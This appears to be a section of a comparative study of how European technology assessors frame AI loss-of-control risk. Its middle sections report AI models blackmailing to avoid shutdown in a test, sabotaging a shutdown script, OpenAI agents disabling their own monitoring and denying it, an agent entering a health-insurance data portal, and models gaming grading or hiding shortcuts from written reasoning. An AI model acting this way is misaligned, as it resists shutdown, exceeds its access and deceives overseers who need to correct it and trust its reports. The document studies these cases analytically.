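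The choice of papers also matters, because searching academic databases for words like "human extinction" was bound to turn up a lot of philosophy. A computer scientist who tests whether a model disables its monitoring program may never use those words, and may publish a preprint or a company report instead of a journal article. Bareis and colleagues admit that the databases leave out some scientific views, but they are referring to the views of critics of existential risk. Their review was available as a preprint, *AI Going Rogue?* (2025), almost five months before the journal published it.

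The review was published sixteen months after its literature search. In December 2024 the British group Apollo Research reported that several models, when given a goal that conflicted with their developers' wishes, sometimes schemed in tests, for instance by trying to switch off the program that supervised them. The search was too early to find this report, but the reviewers were still revising the text in the autumn of 2025. They published their *Full list of literature corpus* (2025), so anyone can check the selection.

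The review's account of American politics is its weakest part. It says that the close ties between the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen and Vice-President JD Vance helped move the existential-risk agenda into the centre of US policy. But Andreessen is an accelerationist, as the review itself says, and his 2023 manifesto treats "existential risk" as one name for a long campaign against technology. AlgorithmWatch's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* notes that Thiel thinks technology is stagnating and fears a world government that would hold it back further. Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *The Discourse on Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, which is otherwise about as sceptical as the review, reports that the new administration treats AI safety as a thing of the past.

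A more careful version of the claim would be accurate. People who fear superintelligence and people who want to build it first both believe that it is possible and would be enormously powerful, and this belief influences American policy. It also influenced a 2024 California bill that would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed the bill, but a narrower law followed in 2025.

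Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues examined the sceptics in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2026). They reconstruct three arguments that circulate mostly in the media:

- Talk of extinction distracts from present harms.
- The real danger is people who misuse AI.
- People would have many opportunities to intervene before a catastrophe.

Bareis and colleagues rely on the distraction argument when they write that resources spent on one future are lost to other problems. This is true of budgets, but researchers can measure whether it also happens with public concern. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) of the University of Zurich ran experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States for their paper *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*. They found that reading about existential risk did not make people less worried about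 present harms. They studied newspaper readers, though, and a parliamentary committee has less time to divide among issues.

The argument about misuse can be true without making loss of control less likely. The argument about opportunities to intervene is stronger, because companies can test a model many times before they release it. But it depends on the tests revealing the problem, and they might not if the model recognises that it is being tested.

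### Thirty questions to the government

In the summer of 2025, members of the right-wing AfD asked the German government thirty questions about AI that protects itself or changes its own code. *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen und Maßnahmen der Bundesregierung* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2025) contains the questions and the government's answers of 21 July.

The questioners relied on a news article about Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May. They wrote that the model had threatened a fictional employee in 84 per cent of the scenarios to prevent its own shutdown, and that it had shown a willingness to search the dark web for illegal substances. The system card, a report Anthropic published with the model, describes narrower findings. Testers ran a single scenario many times, in which the model played an assistant at an invented company and read emails revealing that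 a new system would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The 84 per cent refers to runs in which the emails said the replacement would share the model's values. The testers had deliberately left the model a choice between blackmail and accepting its replacement, and they reported that when it had other options it preferred them, such as pleading with the people in charge. The dark web searches were a separate problem in earlier versions, which followed harmful instructions too readily.

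In the same month, Palisade Research, a Californian group, reported a case that involved no blackmail. It gave models a series of maths problems, warned them that a script would shut down the computer before they had finished, and explicitly told them to allow this. OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs. Nobody had told it to value its survival, so the simplest explanation is that training had rewarded it for finishing tasks. This is more useful evidence than the blackmail for the question in the ITAS tender, because it suggests that a model can resist shutdown merely to finish its task.

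The government answered that it had no further information on the Claude test, although Anthropic had published its report on the test online two months earlier. The government said it drew on various sources, including the International AI Safety Report, but that report had come out in January, before the test. Germany had Antonio Krüger on the safety report's advisory panel. According to DFKI's *Erstes Key Update für den AI Safety Report*, the panel's researchers have since begun to publish interim updates because a yearly report falls behind.

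On almost everything else the government referred to EU law. It gave one answer to four questions, including how it would prevent self-protective models from becoming uncontrollable and whether it was considering a moratorium. It wrote that the AI Act regulates models, the AI Office in Brussels supervises them, and Germany plans no rules of its own. This answer was legally sound, since the Act sets common rules so that member states do not each write their own, but it left Germany relying on an office that could not yet enforce the model rules. When asked whether independent commissions would analyse the risks before new models were approved, the government explained that the Act requires no approval, only notification for models with systemic risk.

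Two of the government's answers suggest that officials had not quite recognised the subject. The AfD members asked about compulsory "sandboxing" to stop experimental systems from spreading uncontrolled. In computer security, a sandbox is a sealed environment in which a program can do no damage. The government replied that the AI Act provides for *Reallabore*, supervised schemes in which companies try out new products, which are also called sandboxes in English. It did not discuss security sandboxes, which are meant to contain systems like the OpenAI agents that broke out of an internal test a year later. The AfD members also asked what the government requires of the AI projects it funds to prevent systems from modifying themselves. The government answered that most of these projects are research and fall under the Act's research exemptions.

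According to the answers, the government spent about 9.4 million euros in 2023 and 7.9 million in 2024 on interdisciplinary research into safe and responsible AI. It gave a further 50 million a year to five university centres whose work includes such questions.

### Germany argues about AGI

In September 2025 the Plattform Lernende Systeme ("learning systems platform"), a government-funded expert network, published a short paper titled *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*. Its method is close to vision assessment. It compares what researchers, companies, science fiction and society mean by AGI, what interest each has in it and what critics object to. The paper describes fear of losing control as a concern of the public, which it says takes fiction as its frame of reference. A few pages later, however, it includes Geoffrey Hinton's worry about loss of control among the views of leading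 experts.

The network's experts expect that in the short term the danger will come from whoever controls the machine, such as a company or a state that uses it to extend its power, rather than from the machine itself. Three of them comment at the end. Kristian Kersting, who had told the Bundestag about Germany's lack of computing power, says that AI lacks common sense and fails when it meets something new. Jessica Heesen, an ethicist in Tübingen, calls superintelligence only an interesting thought experiment. Catrin Misselhorn, a philosopher in Göttingen, thinks a superintelligence that wants to destroy humanity is unlikely, and adds that a lack of predictability and control is a structural feature of AI.

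Misselhorn's two remarks are more closely connected than the paper suggests. The argument about extinction concerns capable machines that people can neither predict nor control, not the film villain that wants to destroy humanity. Kersting's remark has not held up well. Within a year an Anthropic model had found thousands of previously unknown security holes in all the common operating systems and browsers, which a system that fails at anything new would struggle to do. Kersting and Heesen had also been on the panel for Science Media Center's *AGI und Alignment* (2023), a briefing for journalists, so German reporters had been hearing about the subject from some of the same people for two years.

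AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that investigates automated decisions, takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the attention that AGI receives. Its position paper makes three main points:

- People who assume that AGI is coming treat it as a fixed condition of politics, although it is an outcome that a society could promote or avoid.
- Polls of experts yield personal judgements, and multiplying these by countless future lives gives false precision.
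- Extinction looks like a neutral concern because everyone is against it, so it pushes aside disputes about rights and power that are harder to put into numbers.

AlgorithmWatch also describes a route to catastrophe that longtermists neglect, in which human rights violations erode democracy until societies can no longer cooperate against any great danger. This resembles Atoosa Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative risk, and neither account explains how collapse would lead to extinction.

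The first point is the best, and people who fear extinction make it too. Von Wendt told Heil that nobody needs machines that can do everything and that developers should stick to specialised ones. He and AlgorithmWatch disagree about which danger matters most, but both want societies to decide what kinds of AI a company may build. The point about large numbers is weaker, because the case for acting does not depend on counting future lives. AlgorithmWatch also argues that companies like to talk about extinction because doing so does not threaten their profits. That argument fits general warnings, but not demands for a moratorium or for the compulsory approval that Altman came to oppose.

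The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to the liberal FDP, is more suspicious. It traces the debate to a few billionaires who gave hundreds of millions of dollars to groups connected with effective altruism, and warns that the Anglo-American discussion must not enter Europe unnoticed. AlgorithmWatch does put one American funder's spending on safety research at 336 million dollars, but the contrast with the German government's 7.9 million euros may reflect public funders' inaction as much as private donors' influence.

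In July 2026 Bitkom, the German digital industry association with more than 2,000 member companies, published *AGI Preparedness zur nationalen Priorität machen* (2026). It argues that AGI is plausible between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier, and calls on the government to make preparation a national priority. Bitkom bases its estimate on surveys of researchers, statements by leading individuals, a forecasting website and observed trends, and states the weaknesses of each. Forecasters on the website put even odds on AGI by early 2033. The length of programming tasks that AI can finish on its own, measured by the time a professional would need, doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Since 2024 it has doubled about every three months.

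Bitkom also cites calculations that computing power and data can keep growing at their recent pace until at least 2030. Bareis and colleagues had complained that writers on existential risk ignore the material conditions of AI. Bitkom's staff examined some of these conditions and found that they favor further rapid progress for the next few years. That does not prove that anyone will lose control of AI, but it weakens the hope that shortages will slow AI development in time to prevent it.

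Bitkom's paper mentions loss of control in one list, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and mass manipulation. Five of the association's six demands would help Germany build and use more AI: simpler rules for data centres, more venture capital, easier access to data, more public spending and more skilled workers. Bitkom adds that these measures would be worthwhile even if AGI took much longer, and its members probably wanted them already. A country with its own AI industry would depend less on the United States and China, but that alone would not enable it to control a system that resists correction.

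The sixth demand, which does bear on control, is that the state be able to evaluate the most advanced models itself. Bitkom welcomes a decision by the National Security Council to set up a German AI security institute, and asks for at least 100 million euros to build it and 75 million a year afterwards. Bitkom recommends the British institute as a model. That institute has more than 100 technical staff, and Bitkom estimates that another 150 people in the British government work on AI policy.

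### What is still speculative

In the tender, the review and the interview, German assessors called the whole idea that people could lose control of AI "speculative". After the disclosures of 2026, they need to specify which part they mean. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, October 2026). According to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026), an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of the Australian health insurance system in June. The Australian government learned of it in September.

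Four days after the count of 19, OpenAI described two cases that bear more directly on the argument about extinction. Agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) quotes the company as saying this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents tried too hard to finish their work. OpenAI also said it had no satisfying explanation.

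Anyone who applies the three grades from the ITAS tender to these reports might sort the matter like this:

- Verified knowledge: agents in real use sometimes get round restrictions, weaken monitoring and give false accounts of what they did.
- Well-founded assumption: more capable agents that behave like this will be harder to catch.
- Conjecture: a system could evade determined people permanently, and humanity could die out as a result.

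Assessors could do most to examine the middle grade, which is open to challenge. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many million tasks its agents completed without trouble, so a rate cannot be calculated from the 19 cases. OpenAI found and chose to publish these cases, which suggests that its supervision works at least some of the time. Developers may also fix such faults, as they have fixed others. Google (October 2026) reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that its new model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

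Even if OpenAI's guess about over-persistence is right, the incidents were not harmless, because an agent that switches off its monitoring to finish a task has still switched it off. The argument about extinction relies on the same mechanism. Under the heuristic of Bareis and colleagues, a reader would ask whether OpenAI has an interest in drawing attention to powerful AI. It probably does, but it also has an interest in customers trusting its agents with their data, and reporting that an agent lied about its monitoring works against that interest.

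Google's report also describes a training run in which engineers accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the reasoning that the model writes down before it answers. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone reading only the written reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. If companies report fewer incidents next year, assessors will need to find out whether the agents behave better or have only stopped writing down what they do.

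## Why the framings differed: five explanations tested

ITAS began to study loss of control in 2023. Seven years earlier, a researcher from Nick Bostrom's institute was already advising British MPs on how to prepare for human-level AI. Five explanations might account for this gap, and for the wider difference between the two ways of framing the risk:

- The client: offices such as TAB work for parliaments whose parties have to agree on a topic, so they study questions that a parliament can decide.
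- Method: assessors learn to examine visions of the future, not to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.
- Law and political culture: Germans and other Europeans think about technology in terms of fundamental rights and product safety, and each country has its own accepted ways of testing public knowledge.
- People and money: most AI companies, safety researchers and their funders are in the United States and Britain.
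- Genre: official assessors write alike everywhere, and the real contrast is with scientists and campaigners.

All five explanations could be partly right. TAB's 2023 study of ChatGPT covered uses and left out loss of control, which fits all five, so the study can't help distinguish between them. Doing so requires cases where their predictions differ.

### The client

If the client decides what assessors write about, the same assessors should write about different subjects for different clients. Two projects at ITAS come close to testing this. When the institute's office TAB studied ChatGPT for the Bundestag, loss of control did not come up. When the research ministry paid, Reinhard Heil's team at ITAS spent two years on that subject. The country and the institute were the same, so the client seems to matter, but the timing also differed. TAB published in April 2023, a month before the heads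 of the leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction, and Heil's team started afterwards.

Van Est, Nentwich and colleagues built on the 2014 comparison *Embracing Variety* to map how each European technology assessment office deals with parliament, government, science and society. They concluded that parliamentary technology assessment is much broader than its name suggests. *Modeling Parliamentary Technology Assessment in Relational Terms* (Ganzevles 2015) describes the offices as mediators between these four spheres.

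The model was not designed to explain how assessors write about AI, but it helps. In France, members of parliament do the assessing themselves, and they set out to "demystify" AI. TAB works to parliament's orders and wrote about uses. The Dutch Rathenau Institute and the Norwegian Board of Technology are further from parliament, and both discussed extinction. The assessors who picked the topics for Austria's short notes also mentioned it, but only by name. The Swiss body TA-SWISS is the exception, since it belongs to the academies of sciences but still kept to fields of use. However, it published in 2020, when hardly any official body in Europe was discussing superintelligence. There are too few offices to separate the effect of distance from parliament from the effect of publication date.

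TAB's consensus rule matters less than one might expect. As Grunwald describes the procedure, TAB first sorts the parties' 40 or 50 requests by scientific criteria, practical considerations and its own resources, then proposes a list, which the committee discusses and sometimes changes. A topic can therefore drop out before any party objects to it. TAB has also written about nuclear fusion, climate engineering and autonomous weapons, so the rule has not kept out remote or frightening subjects. The rejected requests would show whether a party asked for a study of loss of control and was vetoed, or whether nobody asked. It seems more likely that nobody asked, given how little the parties had said about the subject before 2025.

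In Britain, a cross-party committee put the existential challenge on its list in 2023, so the need for agreement cannot be the whole obstacle. At the European Parliament, one member's request was enough to get four essays on whether to fear AI. An office needs someone to ask for the work. In *Thinking parliamentary technology assessment politically*, van Est (2019) describes democratic policy making as a way of working out what the problem is, which depends on power and participation as well as scientific puzzling. If no party regards something as a problem, the office that serves the parties is unlikely to study it.

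### Method

Kehl, Albrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Goodbye Expert-Based Policy Advice?*, reviewed TAB's work on digitalisation from 1995 to 2021, thirty studies in all, and recorded which values TAB appealed to in its policy options. A study could count under several headings:

| Value | Studies (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Social goals, such as equal opportunities and consumer protection | 18 |
| Economic goals, such as competitiveness and employment | 17 |
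| Basic rights, such as privacy and human dignity | 14 |
| Protection of the climate, environment and resources | 8 |
| Democratic participation | 7 |

None of the titles mentions artificial intelligence. No heading covers the survival of a population, and the study of autonomous weapons appears only under basic rights. The gap partly reflects the choices of Kehl and Albrecht, who work in the field they were describing and took their headings from the literature on responsible research and sustainability. Still, they know TAB's work well and apparently did not need such a heading, which suggests that the subject was not prominent in that work.

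Method is not the main explanation, because it would lead assessors to avoid catastrophes whoever the client was, and they do not. TAB worked out what would happen in a long blackout, and the Norwegians described four futures with superintelligence, both without needing a probability. Assessors do avoid estimating the probability of a danger that has no historical record.

Technology assessors are familiar with the Delphi survey, a technique for estimating such probabilities. ITAS had planned one of its own, and Saeri and colleagues used one with 272 experts. For each risk, participants spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, once assuming that companies and governments would add no new safeguards and once assuming they would add "pragmatic" ones. They rated only the risks they knew about.

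On average, the respondents put the chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5 per cent without new safeguards and 12 per cent with them. For 18 of the 24 risks, the figure without safeguards was at least 10 per cent. When asked for their three greatest worries, they most often chose AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, followed by the concentration of power and then disinformation. A German technology assessor could also have named the concentration of power and disinformation.

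An assessor would have good reasons to distrust the percentages. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. A costly failure of the financial system would count, so 21.5 per cent is not an estimate of the risk of extinction. Saeri and colleagues point out that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues. They also report that earlier forecasting tournaments, which set the threshold at 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030. Much of that gap must come from the different definitions, and some from the choice of people.

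Method explains how assessors write about loss of control once they have taken it up, but not why some offices took it up years before others. ITAS asked in its tender for conditions and evidence, and the reviewers in Karlsruhe treated probabilities as a warning sign.

### Law and political culture

In *Civic Epistemologies*, Sheila Jasanoff uses the title phrase for the ways a public expects the state to produce, test and use knowledge, which differ between cultures. She developed the idea by comparing how countries regulate biotechnology. *In the Democracies of DNA* (Jasanoff 2005) found systematic differences between Britain, Germany and the United States over abortion, assisted reproduction, stem cells and genetically modified crops. Regulators had to classify new things, such as an embryo in a laboratory dish, as either familiar and manageable or unknown and too risky to accept, and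 their classifications differed between countries.

Jasanoff's *Designs on Nature* describes the American style as contentious. Interested parties bring rival experts and numbers, and the better case is supposed to win. The British trust experienced people with a record of public service. The Germans prefer bodies that represent all the relevant views and work towards a common position. The AI debate followed these styles rather closely. A Senate subcommittee let Sam Altman and his critic Gary Marcus contradict each other in public. Peers in London proposed a small expert commission, and one recalled Mary Warnock's committee on embryos. The Bundestag had nineteen members and nineteen experts work together for two years.

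The three styles explain the form of the debates better than their content. If they determined which dangers a country discusses, Britain and the United States should have differed from each other as much as from Germany, but British and American legislators both heard about extinction. *Regulatory diversity*, a review of Jasanoff's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, noted that European countries also differ among themselves, and the Dutch and Norwegian reports on AI support this.

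Legal tradition is a similarly limited explanation. The EU's tradition of product safety explains why the first draft of the AI Act sorted AI by its uses, but that tradition had not changed when legislators added loss of control to the Act two years later. A human rights approach can also lead to either framing. Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote about deepfakes and the profiling of prisoners, while Norway's human rights institution wrote about superintelligence. Legal culture supplies the vocabulary for discussing AI risk and probably also influences newspapers, since *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a comparison of news coverage in six regions, found that left-leaning European outlets particularly emphasized risks to society and to legal rights.

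German history poses another problem for the cultural explanation. Tens of thousands of West Germans had marched against nuclear reactors, and Hans Jonas's book arguing that nobody may gamble with humanity's existence had become a bestseller there. If culture explained the framing, Germany should have been the first country to worry about a machine that could end humanity.

### What surveys show about publics and experts

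Polls do not support the explanation that British politicians discussed extinction because British voters feared it. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports on an August 2025 survey in nine countries, which let people choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Depending on the country, 9 to 16 per cent chose robots or AI, and 53 to 65 per cent chose nuclear war. *Public adoption, sentiment, feelings and regulatory demands on AI, Big Tech*, by English, Posthofen and colleagues, reports that AI came one point behind the death of the bees on average.

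Publics do differ in their general view of AI. YouGov found that 31 to 36 per cent of people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States expected more harm than good from it, against 14 to 27 per cent in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports a Mandate poll of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries, in which 50 per cent of Americans and 46 per cent of Britons thought AI was already harming society, compared with 35 per cent in continental Europe. In Germany, 41 per cent gave a neutral answer or did not know. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the share of Germans who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose by 12 percentage points between 2022 and 2025.

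The stereotype of the anxious German and the optimistic American is therefore wrong for AI, at least for now. Attitudes don't divide neatly between English-speaking and other countries either. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* reported on a 2026 poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British firm Public First. Americans and Canadians were the most negative, followed by the French, who were more negative than the British and the Germans. Many respondents described AI that "takes control", so YouGov's figures on extinction may already be out of date.

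Booth (2025), in *'Anglosphere' most nervous about rise of AI, global survey finds*, offers low trust in government as one reason for the English-speaking countries' unease. In an Ipsos poll of 23,000 adults in 30 countries, people appeared to be more nervous where they had less trust in their governments to regulate AI. This would fit the cultural explanation, because people who expect the state to test a product before it reaches them have less to fear from it. But a correlation across countries could have many causes. Countries differ much less in what people want from government. In every country they surveyed, English and colleagues found that a majority wanted effective regulation even if it slows AI down.

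The best evidence on experts comes from the 2023 survey of AI researchers that the Norwegian assessors had cited. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) breaks down the answers by the region where respondents had studied for their first degree. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 5 per cent for both Europe and North America, and 10 per cent for Asia. If national upbringing made people see the danger differently, the European and North American medians should differ, but they are the same.

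Some scientists reject the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, who declined to take part because he thought the questions took the extinction scenario for granted. He may be right that this raised the risk estimates, but it would have raised them for Europeans and Americans alike, so the comparison between the two groups is more reliable than the figures themselves.

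The 2026 Delphi study could have provided a second test. Of the participants whose region Saeri and colleagues list, 91 came from North America and 76 from Europe, enough for a rough comparison. They published no breakdown of the results by region, but they put their data online, so someone else could attempt one.

### People and money

The companies that build the most capable systems are overwhelmingly American. According to the 2025 AI Index, American institutions produced 40 notable AI models in 2024, Chinese institutions 15 and European institutions three. Private investors put about 109 billion dollars into AI in the United States that year and 4.5 billion in Britain. Britain's strength is in people and institutions. It has Google DeepMind's headquarters, and it had Bostrom's institute in Oxford and still has its counterpart in Cambridge. In 2023 its government gave an initial 100 million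 pounds to the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute.

Funders define AI safety research differently, so their figures are hard to compare. AlgorithmWatch attributes 336 million dollars to one American funder, and the German government's figure for 2024 is 7.9 million euros. A ratio between them would be unreliable, but the sums suggest why a German committee would have had few experts on loss of control to consult.

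Funding can also give politicians access to experts. In October 2023 Politico reported that a network financed by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that pays for much safety research, was covering the salaries of AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. In Britain contact needed less organisation, because Oxford is an hour from Westminster. Researchers from Bostrom's circle gave evidence from 2016 on. The experts who opened the Bundestag committee's hearing in 2024 came from business associations and computer science departments and spoke about computing power.

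Familiarity with AI risk does seem to go together with concern about it. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had thought a lot about extinction gave a median estimate of 9 per cent, and those who had thought little about it gave 5 per cent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, found that many AI experts knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least were also the least worried. A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether understanding the argument makes people worry, which is the usual reading, because people who are already worried are also more likely to read about it.

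The same difficulty affects interviews with people inside the companies. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited, in the summer of 2025. Twenty of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than employees of the leading companies that this automation would lead to explosive improvement in AI. The employees may know more, or they may have joined because they already expected such growth. Either way, the researchers' views differed by workplace, and nearly all the leading companies are outside the EU.

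France and Norway do not fit this explanation. Paris has Mistral, and for years it had Yann LeCun's research laboratory at Meta, yet French legislators asked governments to stop focusing only on risks. Norway has no leading AI company and no large funder of safety research, yet its assessors wrote more about superintelligence than any others in Europe. The president of the United States, home to most of the companies and much of the money, calls existential risk a hoax. Being close to the industry gives politicians stronger opinions about extinction, but it does not determine what those opinions are.

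### Assessors in different countries write alike

The Government Accountability Office's 2025 assessment of generative AI is the strongest evidence that genre matters more than nation. It came from the country with the most laboratories and the loudest warnings, yet it covered much the same issues as TAB. British parliamentary advisers also wrote about AI in health care and education. Some German scientists and campaigners gave warnings like those heard in California. The Federation of German Scientists went further than the Asilomar signatories it was criticising, and Karl von Wendt wanted red lines. Some of the sharpest attacks on talk of extinction came from Americans, among them Timnit Gebru.

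But scientists are not united either. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether the few powerful voices in the public debate represented them. Karanam, a member of the team, summarises the survey in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answers the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". This need not contradict the median of 5 per cent, since someone can give extinction a one in twenty chance and still worry more about disinformation because it is already happening. The contrast is therefore between official assessors and a particular group of scientists who have chosen to warn.

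American senators did warn of mass death, though their main concern was different. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) includes a statement by Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King that advanced AI could one day help someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. Assessors have always been willing to study dangers like these, which have a known mechanism.

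The Commons science committee and the Bundestag's committees belong to the same genre, and neither consists of trained assessors. Yet the British MPs listed the existential challenge in 2023, and no Bundestag committee has done anything comparable. Part of the reason must be procedure. A British select committee chooses its own inquiries and summons its own witnesses, while a Bundestag committee spends most of its time on bills and motions from the government or the parties. The British also had the witnesses nearby. The client and the supply of witnesses together explain this case better than genre does.

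### Is "national tradition" too loose an idea?

A critic could say that national traditions can be used to explain any outcome. Supposedly, Germans feared reactors in 1980 because Jonas and the protest movement had made them cautious, and paid little attention to an AI takeover in 2020 because technology assessment had made them sober. If they had done the opposite in both years, someone could have found a tradition to explain that too. Jasanoff acknowledges part of this difficulty in a talk reported in the STEPS Centre's *Science, Knowledge, Power & Politics*, leaving open whether civic epistemologies exist only at the level of the state, what to do about variation within states, and how many there are.

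The best reply is to define a tradition by the working rules that people hand on, rather than by nation. Assessors start from a technology's uses, offer options instead of recommendations, and treat distant futures as visions. Anyone can check the history of these rules and of the people who carried them. Christopher Coenen worked on nanotechnology for TAB before he wrote about human enhancement for the European Parliament, and ITAS now helps write the reports that Austrian politicians read.

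Much of this tradition came from the United States. The Bundestag modelled TAB on an American office. Grunwald traces the assessors' idea of their task to the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought that politics exists to regulate the indirect effects of people's actions on others, and that everyone should have a say in it. Jürgen Habermas adapted the idea in Germany, and assessors took it from him. The Government Accountability Office and TAB both descend from the same American office, so it is unsurprising that they write alike.

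This version of the claim would be false if offices that follow these rules regularly put extinction first. So far only the Norwegian board has come close, and it did so by relaxing the rule that assessments start from uses, while still estimating no probabilities. The tradition seems to be weakest where assessors are free to choose their subject.

### The explanations against the cases

In the table, "yes" means the explanation would lead one to expect the outcome, "no" means it would lead one to expect a different outcome, and a dash means it does not apply.

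| Case and outcome | Client | Method | Law and culture | People and money | Genre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAB on ChatGPT, 2023: uses only | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| US Government Accountability Office on generative AI, 2025: uses only | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Austrian note, 2018: names existential risk | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Dutch scan, 2023: discusses extinction in a box | yes | partly | no | no | no |
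| Norwegian report, 2025: four futures with superintelligence | yes | partly | partly | no | no |
| ITAS, from 2023: studies loss of control as speculation | yes | yes | no | partly | partly |
| Federation of German Scientists, 2018: demands safeguards before strong AI exists | yes | no | partly | partly | yes |
| House of Commons science committee, 2023: lists the existential challenge | partly | – | partly | yes | no |
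| EU Code of Practice, 2025: companies must assess loss of control | – | – | no | yes | yes |
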